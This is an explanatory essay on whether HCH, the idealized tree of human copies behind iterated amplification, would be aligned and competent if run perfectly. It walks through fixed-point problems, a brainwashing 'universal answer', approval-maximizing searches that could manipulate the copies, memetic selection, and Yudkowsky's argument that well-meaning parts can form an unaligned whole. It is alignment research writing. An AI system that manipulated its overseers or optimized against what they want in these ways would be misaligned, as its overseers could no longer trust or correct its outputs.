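# Whether HCH would be safe and trustworthy if it were run perfectly

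## What HCH is and what "run perfectly" assumes

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary question-answering system from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It consists of as many copies of one person as necessary. Each copy gets a question and a fixed time to think, and may ask further copies its own questions, who may do the same. Nobody could build HCH, since it would require exact copies of a human mind and perhaps unlimited computing power. It matters because some proposals for training AI systems are meant to produce a system that would answer as HCH would if the training worked perfectly. If HCH itself gives foolish or corrupted answers, better training only brings the system closer to those answers.

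Opinions differ on whether HCH would be safe if it were run perfectly. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) hopes that HCH can be made safe because it contains only humans and we can control what they do. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about guarantees for trained systems, thinks that even a faithful simulation of HCH would leave the alignment problem unsolved because HCH is "probably not aligned".

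### The definition

HCH comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post of 29 January 2016 that he republished in 2018. Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he then knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

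An earlier version, which Adam Shimi quotes in *Epistemology of HCH*, used the phrase "considered judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude after thinking about a question long and well. In that version, the person spends a few days on the question with all the usual tools (programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that instantly returns the person's considered judgment about any other question.

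As an equation, the definition is:

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

Here q is a question and H is the person's behaviour, which takes a question and access to a system that answers further questions, and returns the answer the person would write. HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so it is a fixed point, meaning that a person with HCH as a helper answers exactly as HCH does. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of systems with two parameters, the person and the time each copy gets. Hugh with an hour per question gives a different HCH from Hugh with a day.

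A small example shows the mechanism. Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on splitting up difficult thinking, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose that in the time allowed the person can multiply by a single digit, add, and put zeros on the end of a number, and no more. A tree with three levels is then enough:

- **Level 1.** The first copy receives "351 × 5019" and asks two questions, "300 × 5019" and "51 × 5019".
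- **Level 2.** The copy with "300 × 5019" asks for 3 × 5019. The copy with "51 × 5019" asks for 5 × 5019.
- **Level 3.** Two copies do these sums unaided and return 15,057 and 25,095.

The copies now pass their answers back up the tree. On level 2, one copy appends two zeros to 15,057 and returns 1,505,700. The other appends one zero to 25,095, adds 5,019, and returns 255,969. The copy at the top adds the two results and answers 1,761,669, which is correct. The tree has five copies, a depth of three, and a branching factor of two, meaning that each copy may ask up to two questions. The copy who multiplied 3 by 5,019 never learned what the result was for. Factored cognition is the hope that much harder thinking can also be split into small tasks, each done by someone who does not see the whole.

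### Where the recursion ends

That tree ended at level 3 only because the two copies there answered without asking anyone, which the equation doesn't guarantee. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process could ever stop, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, H(q, HCH) is just HCH(q), and the equation becomes HCH(q) = HCH(q). This is true of any system, so it doesn't determine what the machine would reply.

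The commenter Vaniver explained that Hugh avoids this problem by answering the questions he can and splitting up the ones he can't. If asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that he could do it using three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. He can also send down a record of the questions asked so far, so that a copy notices a loop in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

The equation has exactly one solution if each copy only asks questions smaller than the one it received, on some measure of size that cannot shrink forever. Copies answer the smallest questions alone, so H determines those answers, which determine the answers to the next smallest questions, and so on upward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long analysis of how to use AI models that predict text, makes the same point about the training schemes that aim at HCH. It also warns that people may not always manage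 to produce strictly smaller questions. For example, whether to believe a witness may depend on whether the story is plausible, which may in turn depend on whether to believe the witness.

Without that condition the equation can have several solutions, some of them unpleasant. The commenter cousin_it gave Christiano the example of a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. If Hugh always asks a copy for a second opinion before he replies, the equation holds when every copy gives sound answers, but it also holds when every copy returns the universal answer. In cousin_it's other example, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy would hear this from the copy below and pass it on, though no copy would ever have had the proof.

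Christiano conceded that when the chain of questions never ends, specifying the person does not specify HCH. If one of the solutions is bad, he replied, "you need to do work to rule it out". He would not count on a method finding the good solution by itself. In practice, the choice might be accidental. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that if a model in training predicts what the finished system will output, the early models' predictions could determine which solution the training reaches.

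There may also be no solution. Suppose Hugh asks the machine whether it will answer yes or no to the question he has been given, then gives the opposite answer. No fixed answer is consistent with this, but a machine that answers yes or no at random, with equal probability, would be. Abram Demski has modelled HCH with machines of roughly this kind, called bounded reflective oracles, which Shimi describes as probabilistic machines that can handle questions about themselves.

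The simplest remedy is to limit the number of calls. In Ought's version, each copy receives a number of calls along with its question and decides how many of them each subquestion may use. The calls eventually run out, so the tree must end. Ought writes this as f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n), where x is the task and n the total number of calls, and treats HCH as the case where n has no limit. But the answer now depends on n and may not settle as n grows. With the contrary Hugh, for example, it would flip each time the tree became one level deeper.

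A bottom also rules out the universal answer as a free-standing solution, since a copy who asks nobody never receives it. A copy could still write such a text unprompted. Whether the text would then spread as an attractor, a message that tends to make its recipient write another like it, depends on what people are like.

### Weak and strong HCH

The 2016 definition describes what people now call weak HCH, in which a copy sends a question and gets one answer, with no follow-up. In strong HCH, which Christiano introduced later, copies can exchange several messages and pass on references to other copies. Writers often use "HCH" for either version, and Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

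The difference matters even for routine tasks. A weak HCH cannot sort a list of a million entries, because the first copy cannot read the list in the time allowed or copy it into a question. Ought's solution is the pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A copy can pass the pointer on without looking at the data, or open it and see a small part. Pointers can also stand for copies. After an exchange, the asker has a pointer to the other copy as it was at that moment, including its memory of the conversation. The asker can then send that copy a follow-up question, or return to an earlier state and ask something else. This lets a copy that is unsure whether to answer in miles or kilometres ask instead of guessing.

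Pointers also make the system far more general. Ought notes that pointers and recursion are enough to carry out any computation, because each copy could perform a single step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, while seeing only one spot on the machine's tape. This removes one limit on what HCH can do, but it raises a new worry that the copies might faithfully run a program none of them understands.

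### What the idealization removes and what it keeps

Iterated amplification is the training scheme meant to bring a real system towards HCH. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a loop. A model starts out answering at random, and a person answers questions by putting subquestions to it. At first the model's replies are useless and the person can answer only the questions that need no help, but the model trains on those answers and learns to give them. The person can then rely on the model for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which become the next training material. If all goes well, the result approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person. HCH is the fixed point of this procedure, and Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely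 large model and infinite training time. The 2018 experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They showed that the loop can be stable, but not whether people can split up real questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists the scheme among the proposed methods for overseeing AI systems, and describes which tasks divide usefully as an open problem.

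Idealized HCH leaves out most of what could go wrong in that loop. It has no imitation error, because every copy is the person, whereas a trained model only resembles the person. Christiano's post separates this ideal from versions that someone could build. In one of these, a prediction algorithm guesses what the person would say after consulting the algorithm's own guesses, so its mistakes can enter at every level. Idealized HCH also has no training error, because it contains no trained model that could have picked up a different aim that happened to produce the right answers during training. Finally, running a copy uses no resources, and the time a copy spends waiting for a reply doesn't count toward its time limit. Ought explains that this last assumption is necessary because the whole tree would otherwise have to finish within the time given to the copy at the top, and there would be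 little point in having a tree.

Each copy keeps all the person's limits. It still has only its hour or its day, starts out knowing what the person knows, and has the same habits and weaknesses. Suppose that Hugh tends to swap digits when he is in a hurry, and the copy who multiplies 3 by 5019 returns 15,507 instead of 15,057. The first copy then answers 1,806,669, which is wrong by 45,000, even though every part of the system has worked as specified. Asking the same question again would not help if an exact copy in the same situation makes the same mistake.

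Habits include whatever the person has agreed to do beforehand. Hugh with a rulebook, or with a month of practice at splitting up questions, is a different H from Hugh with neither. Hubinger accordingly expects the alignment of HCH to depend heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. Any claim that HCH is safe or unsafe is therefore about a particular person following particular instructions, though people on both sides often leave these details out.

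### Three questions and three readings

Much of the dispute about HCH is hard to follow because people switch between asking whether it is competent, whether it is aligned, and whether it is safe to act on its answers.

HCH is competent when its answers are good enough for the questions it is asked, whatever its aims. Cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per copy and one day for each copy. That comes to about 1.1 billion copies, or some three million years of work. Christiano thought it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but admitted that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether many short efforts can achieve what one long effort can, and nobody in the exchange doubts the copies'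 good intentions.

HCH is aligned when its answers serve what the person wants and no other aim shapes them. An aligned HCH can still make mistakes. It can also be nearly useless, as it would be if the copies refused every question except simple arithmetic, so calling it aligned means little without saying how much it can do. Conversely, a tree of copies could solve hard problems while its answers come to serve some other end, for instance through memetic selection, in which messages that people tend to pass on become common whether or not they are true. Christiano expected that a more guarded person would make HCH less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could make it both capable and aligned.

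Whether it is safe to act on an answer depends on more than capability and alignment. A weak system may be quite safe to use if it says "I don't know" at the right moments, and an aligned one can be sincerely wrong about something irreversible. Joe Collman describes a stranger case in an argument that Shimi applies to HCH. If the copies want what is best for the world, they may reply with something they consider more valuable than an answer to the question, such as a cure for a type of cancer. The asker might be glad to have it, but could do harm by mistaking it for an answer to the original question and acting on it, even though the copies were both capable and well-meaning.

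Shimi contributes a distinction between three ways of reading HCH, which sorts these questions fairly well. He first rejects the idea that HCH explains something in nature, since nobody can observe enlightened judgment and check HCH against it.

HCH can instead be read as a definition of good judgment, and the question of whether it is aligned belongs to this reading. The definition should fit our firmest intuitions about good judgment, for instance that it draws on several perspectives, does not change without new information, and addresses the question asked. Collman's altruists are a case where HCH fails the last of these. But if good judgment simply means whatever HCH outputs, HCH is aligned by definition and there is nothing to dispute. The question is meaningful only if we have some independent idea of what the person would conclude after long thought, and whether a tree of copies would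 conclude the same is itself disputed.

HCH can also be treated as a scheme for real systems to approximate. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts and time to consider every option. That definition provides a target but no way to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH comes with a structure. The questions are then how closely a real system could approximate HCH, what resources that would take, and how well real people do when they work in trees. This is half of the question of competence, and Ought's experiments address it. Shimi warns against taking such experiments as evidence about alignment, because treating HCH as a scheme to approximate assumes that HCH is what we want.

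The other half concerns HCH as a model of computation, with the person replaced by an idealized component, and asks what a tree of such components could compute. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives such a result for AI models that call themselves on subtasks. They gain nothing over a model that does all its reasoning in a single context if the depth of recursion is fixed, but become exponentially more powerful if it is unbounded. If this carries over to HCH, the number of levels matters a great deal. But such theorems take the component's behaviour as given, and in HCH the component is a person whom its defenders describe as cooperative, intelligent and reasonable. Shimi thinks that making those words precise is about as hard as defining good judgment.

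Whether it is safe to act on the answers depends on all three readings: the first covers alignment, and the other two cover competence. It also depends on what is at stake for the asker and whether they could tell a bad answer from a good one before acting on it.

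## Choosing a house: the claim that a tree of copies matches one person thinking for a long time

Much of the case for HCH depends on the idea that a large tree of copies, each working for an hour or a day, would reach about the same conclusions as one person who could think for centuries. If so, HCH would be competent wherever long thought is enough. It would also arguably be aligned, because what people conclude after long thought is a fair candidate for what they really want.

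### Considered judgment

The idea is older than the name HCH. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a machine that works out the right answer to "What should the machine do?" and does that, so he has to say what makes an answer right. He fixes a person, a computer and a period of two days, and stores every question and answer as a file of at most one gigabyte. J can be any function that reads a question and immediately writes an answer, however foolish. R[J] is what we get by giving the person the same question, two days, and the use of J as often as they like:

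R[J](Q) = the person's answer to Q after two days with J to consult

In some sense R[J] should be at least as good as J, because the person can always ask J the original question and copy its answer. J is the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that two more days of thought with access to J would change none of its answers. The equation for HCH has the same form. Christiano adds that if J's answers may be random, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists. The theorem applies because there are only finitely many possible files, and a small change in the probabilities of J's answers causes only a small change in the probabilities of the person's answers.

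A function can survive reflection and still be bad, as the universal answer does, so Christiano argues for J's quality separately, based on the strategies available to a person who has J. Chess is his clearest example. To decide whether White can force a win from some position, the person lists White's legal moves and uses J to check whether White still wins after each one, with Black to play. If J's answer is yes for any move, the person answers yes. The person is therefore right about this position if J is right about every position one move later, and can judge finished games without J. By induction, even a poor player who knows the rules would answer correctly for every position, provided they handle repeated positions carefully.

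Christiano's post also describes less tidy strategies. To find the best of many proposals, the person can split them into two groups, ask J for the best of each, and compare the two winners. They can ask J how to approach a question before starting on it. They can also carry out a long computation by doing one step and asking J for the result of the rest. Christiano thought he could use these methods to arrive at physical theories as good as today's. He conceded that few questions break up as easily as chess, but thought that being able to consider every intermediate question would be very powerful even for a messy question like how best to get to the moon.

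Reflection doesn't produce data, so J cannot give the exact weight of Mars unless the person has the information or could collect it in the time available. Reflection also doesn't help someone who lacks strategies for using it. Christiano thinks a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that the child would still play terrible chess. He sees "a good chance" that adults are past some threshold for reflecting usefully, because they know to ask how to approach a question and can use the answer.

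Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, makes a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He imagines a neural network that plays somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to start where the first one stops will not get past the limit, because it gets no outside feedback on whether its moves are improving. Christiano accepts that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't find this a strong objection, because he expects even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers.

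### The house in numbers

Chess is an especially easy case for the argument because its rules define winning. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a more ordinary example. She would be open to living in hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features that matter, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. With enough time, she would look at them all herself. If she had many clones instead, she could have each one examine one feature of one neighbourhood and report to another clone, who would judge the whole neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods would then compete in a knockout tournament, and the result would go to the Cotra at the top.

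Say there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, 20 features per neighbourhood, and an hour's work for each feature. That makes 6,000 neighbourhoods and 120,000 checks. At 2,000 working hours a year, a buyer on their own would need 60 years for the checks alone. The tree would look like this:

| Task | Levels | Copies | What each copy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two neighbourhoods and pass up the better one | 1 to 13 | 5,999 | 2 reports |
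| Judge one neighbourhood as a whole | 14 | 6,000 | 20 reports |
| Check one feature of one neighbourhood | 15 | 120,000 | Records about that feature |

Each comparison eliminates one neighbourhood, so 5,999 comparisons leave a single winner. If every copy takes an hour, the 131,999 copies do about 66 years of work in total. If all the copies on a level work at once, the tree finishes within 15 hours.

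The checks can be divided among the copies because the rent in one neighbourhood doesn't depend on the crime rate in another. It doesn't matter who looks up which, or in what order. The copies need records to look at, for the same reason that J needs data about Mars. They also have an advantage over hired agents, because each copy has the buyer's taste in streets and knows about the buyer's bad knee.

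Trade-offs are harder to divide. Suppose three neighbourhoods get these marks, where 3 is best:

| | Price | Safety | Walkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that the buyer, given any two neighbourhoods, prefers the one that is better on more counts. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Whichever neighbourhood is left out of the first comparison wins, so where the buyer ends up living depends on the order of the comparisons. A single buyer looking at all three files might have the same circular preferences but could notice them. The copy who compares B with C can't, because that copy has never heard of A. One remedy is to decide in advance how much extra rent a safer street is worth and send that figure down with every question, but then the copy at the top has to choose the figure before seeing any neighbourhoods.

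People also find out what they want from a house by looking at houses. After searching forty cities, the buyer may realise that quiet matters more than shops, and go back to places they had crossed off. A copy in the tree might notice something like this about one neighbourhood and put it in its report. But the remark may have to go through as many as 13 copies to reach the top, and each has to think it worth passing on, even if the neighbourhood has just been ruled out. If each of 13 copies passes it on nine times in ten, it reaches the top about one time in four. That may not matter if thousands of copies notice the same thing, but it matters more for a realisation that comes only from having seen forty cities, since no copy has seen that many.

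Idealized HCH can repair some of this because there is no limit on the number of copies. The copy at the top can read the first result, change the criteria and run the whole tree again, and ten changes of mind would take only about 1.3 million copies. It can also begin by asking what house-buyers tend to regret. This works for second thoughts that one copy can write down in a few paragraphs and another can absorb within the hour. It is hard to say how many of the important ones are like that, even for houses.

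### How the claim narrowed

Cotra was answering John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in a discussion of how people might supervise AI models that know more than they do. Wentworth had compared this to drawing up a contract, where a business owner knows roughly what they want and a lawyer knows the law, but neither knows what the other does. He expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract than the two working together. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that this was a hope behind iterated amplification. Wentworth objected that the scheme adds people but doesn't give anyone more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely, and suggested that perhaps a team of 2^100 copies of the owner (about 10^30) could draft the contract as well as the expert.

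Wentworth then asked where people got the idea that HCH would bring the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time, because he saw no reason to expect "anything remotely similar". The question was fair, because the copies don't build up knowledge as one person would. Two thousand copies working for an hour each put in about as many hours as a person studying for a year, but the last copy starts out knowing no more law than the first, apart from whatever its question contains.

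After Cotra gave the house example, Wentworth concluded that the argument was "basically assuming that problems factor". Cotra agreed, and said that in a larger alignment scheme, the question that has to break down into manageable subquestions is how good an AI's proposed action is. She used "a human thinking a long time" as shorthand for the job HCH is meant to do, and said there was no guarantee that it would work out. The commenter Raemon had understood the equivalence between HCH and one person thinking for a long time as a hope, and Ought as an organisation founded to test it. Christiano confirmed that this was what he had in mind, "if all goes well".

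Shah conceded the most, writing that the equivalence doesn't have to be literally true. He said the argument for safety depends on something like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert, and he treated the comparison with long thought mostly as an aid to intuition. Wentworth thought this made more sense. He still disliked the older phrase because it suggests that a tree and a long-thinking person have a similar structure, which they don't, and Shah agreed.

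The narrower claim is easier to believe but proves less. If the tree matched the buyer's sixty years of looking, its choice would be the buyer's own considered choice. A team that is only as good as an expert at picking houses could be working in an estate agent's interest. Christiano wrote in the same exchange that talk of a human thinking for a long time presumes alignment, which HCH doesn't automatically have, though neither would a human who somehow lived for 10,000 years. He added that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to define it.

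Coherent extrapolated volition, which Shimi compared with HCH, deals with that problem by describing only the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set it out as an objective for a future AI. In Shimi's short version, people learn all the facts and consider every option. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, they would also know themselves perfectly, and the AI would act on their wishes only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. For a single house-buyer, the result is the house they would pick if they knew all 6,000 neighbourhoods and their own mind. That house is hard to object to, whereas supporters of HCH have to argue that the tree picks the right one.

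### The argument from exact imitation

If the tree isn't the same as the person thinking for longer, we need a separate argument that it is aligned. The usual argument starts from the claim that an exact imitation of a person does whatever the person would do, and so has the person's values. Yudkowsky grants this in his critique. He is willing to call Christiano "reasonably aligned" and thinks a civilization of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". But he doubts that the scheme would produce such a civilization, because its simulated people work for only a day.

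His example of a program that solves Rubik's Cube shows a problem that exact imitation would avoid. Suppose we train an AI to write such programs and score each program by running it. A good score shows that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. It is much easier to test for a wanted result than to rule out every possible unwanted one. But if an exact copy of a person writes the program, it contains a hidden transmitter only if that person would have put one in. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation, which idealized HCH has by definition, would avoid the problem, but he thinks it implausible in practice, so his plans for real systems rely on other methods.

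Hubinger uses a similar argument to choose between training schemes. He asks what a model with a perfect score would be like, and whether every such model would at least be trying to do what we want. In a scheme that rewards the model for imitating a person who can consult it, the perfect model is HCH, so we can reason about a tree of people. If the reward is that person's approval, the tree also contains models trying to win approval, which Hubinger thinks people give too easily. He says we have no way to know what perfect play would look like in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

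HCH, by contrast, "is just a bunch of humans after all", and Hubinger thinks this makes a strong case for it if we can instruct the humans not to do things like run arbitrary programs. One commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it frequently does things no single intelligent person would decide on. The comparison is a little unfair to HCH. Societies often do what nobody wants because their members want different things. For example, depositors who each try to withdraw their money first can ruin a sound bank. Copies of one person working on one question have much less to compete for.

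But some failures need no conflict. Suppose every copy in the house tree honestly reports any cause for concern, and every copy who compares two neighbourhoods picks the one with fewer reported concerns. The winner will tend to be a place about which the copies found hardly any records. No copy meant to favour poorly documented neighbourhoods, and each could defend its own decision. Yudkowsky's main objection is a more serious version of this problem. He argues that the copies' values cannot guide a tree that is doing something none of them understands.

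### What caution costs

Hubinger's condition about instructions also limits what the copies can do. Stepping through a long computation was one of the strategies that made considered judgment look so powerful, and a ban on arbitrary programs would rule out much of it. William Saunders, who has written about several versions of amplification, thought the copies would also need instructions not to search through all possible texts for the one that wins the most approval.

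Such a search is the house tournament with different entrants. A knockout among 6,000 real neighbourhoods is harmless, but the entrants could instead be all texts of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space. That knockout would have about 10^143 entrants but take only 476 rounds, and idealized HCH has enough copies to hold it. The winner would be whatever text most impresses the copies doing the comparing. Christiano himself warned that a brute-force search may turn up something "very persuasive without being accurate". Saunders worried that HCH would need searches of this sort to solve many problems.

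The person in Christiano's post can be careful by asking before each step whether it might introduce an error, repeating a comparison in a different way, or asking whether reading an answer would lead them into a mistake. These checks take more copies, but idealized HCH has as many as it needs. The checks must still remove more errors than they add. Suppose 5% of reports are wrong and a check corrects 80% of those. The share of wrong reports falls to 2.9% if the check also introduces errors into 2% of the correct reports, but rises to 5.75% if it does so in 5% of them. Christiano's intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them.

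If the buyer tells every copy to ignore any report it can't follow and check within its hour, the tree becomes harder to mislead, but it can no longer use anything that takes more than an hour to understand, however many copies it has. Christiano expected this trade-off in buildable versions of HCH if the person in them were more guarded, and it applies to the ideal version too. Hubinger seems willing to accept it. He expects that an HCH made of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. The rule would do little harm when choosing a house, since few facts about a neighbourhood take an hour to grasp. It would do far more if the question required calculus and the buyer had never learned any.

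## Hessian-free optimization: whether a tree can safely use ideas no member understands

Yudkowsky's best-known challenge to HCH is a puzzle in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), posed after Christiano asked him to name a task at which such a system would get stuck. The puzzle involves copies of someone who is clever but knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day in total and then stops. By evening, it can understand algebra but nothing more advanced. How could such copies together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks? Yudkowsky rules out one solution, in which the copies merely act as the parts of a computer that runs an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a program that can reason as broadly as a person).

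He doubts that the copies could do it. He also worries that if they did, their good intentions might have no influence on the result.

### What the method does

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The usual procedure calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

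This goes slowly where the ground is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Suppose there are only two weights, x and y, and the error is

E = 50x² + ½y²

The lowest point is at x = 0, y = 0. The slope is 100x in the x direction and y in the y direction. Starting from x = 1, y = 1, a step of more than 0.02 times the slope overshoots so far in the x direction that the error grows. With steps of 0.01 times the slope, x reaches zero after one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 0.01.

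Curvature is how fast the slope changes. Here it is 100 along x and 1 along y. Dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction gives the exact distance to the bottom, so a single step is enough.

In a real network, moving one weight also changes the slope along the others, so the curvature is a table, called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. For a million weights it has a trillion entries, far too many to work out at every step. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit without computing the full table. It measures the slope, moves a tiny distance in some direction and measures the slope again. The difference shows how the slope changes in that direction, which is all the method needs from the table. It repeats this in a series of directions, each chosen using the earlier results, to find a good step.

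Yudkowsky calls his example, Hessian-free optimization, slightly obsolete because nobody uses the method any more. He chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. A second derivative can be pictured as acceleration, but he knows of no picture that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if there were one, he thinks someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. One copy therefore can't rely on a metaphor, the obvious way to explain a difficult idea to another copy within a day.

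### The argument about parts and wholes

The argument starts from a point on which Yudkowsky expects Christiano to agree: a system made of well-meaning parts need not do good as a whole. It then goes roughly like this:

1. A person's values affect only the things that the person understands.
2. Nobody who starts from arithmetic can understand Hessian-free optimization within a day.
3. If a tree of one-day copies uses the method anyway, the understanding exists only in the pattern of messages between them.
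4. No copy can then tell whether the tree is using the method for good or ill, so the copies' values cannot steer it.

It follows only that the copies' goodness is no reason to expect a good result, not that the tree would do harm. Yudkowsky thinks the case for HCH needs a narrower assumption that is true and implies that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He says he doesn't know which assumption Christiano wants to use.

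The first step does not require every copy to understand every choice. The copy who multiplied 3 by 5,019 had no idea what the product was for, and this did no harm because the copy at the top understood the plan. Yudkowsky worries about a tree in which no copy has a full view of which actions have which consequences and why. By assumption, no copy would have that view if the tree used Hessian-free optimization.

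He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the man cannot. If the man's lack of understanding doesn't carry over to the room, he sees no reason to expect the man's alignment to carry over either. For example, the man has no way to make the room order what he likes from a Chinese menu.

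In an earlier conversation, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

The comparison is a little unfair to HCH. Searle's man follows rules that someone else wrote, about symbols that mean nothing to him. The copies write their own questions in their own language, and they can ask what an answer means or what it is for, which Searle's example has to rule out. Asking helps only if the copy can absorb the reply before its day runs out, so the argument depends mostly on its second step.

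### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepts part of this, but replies that his case never rested on the idea that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, meaning processes that push towards a result people don't want, and that the lack of anyone with an overview of the system doesn't cause it alone.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes getting more views, and another group, which doesn't know how views relate to revenue, does this by counting every view three times. Both groups have done what they set out to do, but the higher view count doesn't serve the original purpose of increasing revenue.

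Christiano's plan is to start with weak agents that are free of pressures towards the wrong thing, combine them in ways that add capability without adding such pressures, and repeat. Idealized HCH skips the repeated training, so its safety depends on whether the copies can combine to solve hard problems without creating such pressures.

Yudkowsky describes a failure in which the tree becomes so large that it amounts to a clever genetic algorithm, a program that keeps varying its candidates and retaining those with the highest scores. If the score is the copies' approval, he expects the program to find ways of manipulating them, since people who live for one day "are not secure systems". Christiano agrees that well-meaning copies can carry out unaligned optimization, and says this would put them back with the original problem. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far people can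 decompose thinking. The tree will have to use a dangerous search or fail unless people can split hard problems into pieces that copies understand.

One commenter found this naive, writing that even ordinary employees have interests that conflict with their employers', so of course there is pressure towards misalignment. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure and had never claimed to have done so. He added that employees have an evolutionary history and do a lot of their own thinking, both of which pull them away from what the employer wants. He listed three pressures he was still struggling with: optimization that people run deliberately to stay competitive and may be unable to align, memetic selection, and harmful scheming that sometimes appears in a person's own behaviour. Idealized HCH doesn't have to compete with anyone, but its copies could be just as tempted to run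 a powerful search when they face a hard question.

Another commenter made what seems a better objection. If each copy faithfully carries out its part of a recursive procedure, its values hardly matter, but the quality of the procedure does. The commenter thought that working out whether the procedure was good was just as hard as the alignment problem HCH was meant to solve. A third reader saw Christiano's approach in much the same way but didn't consider this a flaw. On that reading, the copies' good intentions mean that nobody is trying to sabotage the tree, and the rest of its alignment comes from careful thought beforehand about how the copies should act. If that is right, having only humans in HCH is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the safety has to come from their instructions.

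Christiano proposed to "actually run the experiment" to settle the dispute about decomposition. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him. In early tests on five toy tasks, the AI company OpenAI found that iterated amplification did about as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, even though iterated amplification never saw those answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems in those tests, and finding a way to split the problem is what makes Yudkowsky's puzzle hard.

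In the comments, Christiano also saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked whether they had materialized, and Christiano replied, "I think not." He reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier but subject to basically the same difficulties. He said the work had gone much slower than he had hoped, and that readers should count it as further evidence if things didn't look much better in another year.

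### Three million years in one-day pieces

Christiano guessed that a tree with pointers could start without calculus and work out general relativity, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. His tree had ten levels, and each copy had one day and could ask ten questions.

The levels contain 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000,000 copies. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + ... + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111

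At one day each, that is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years. Ten thousand people working every day for the roughly 250 years between the invention of calculus and general relativity would have put in 2.5 million person-years. So the guess isn't absurd as an estimate of total effort, but nobody in the tree has ever worked on anything for more than a day.

Nine in ten copies are also on the bottom level, where they can't ask anyone. Without pointers, a copy on a higher level learns only what is in its question and in the ten answers it gets back. If a copy in another branch has worked out the rules of calculus, someone must fit them into a question short enough for the next copy to read and still have time to use them. With pointers, the tree could build up something like a library, and each copy could read the parts it needed.

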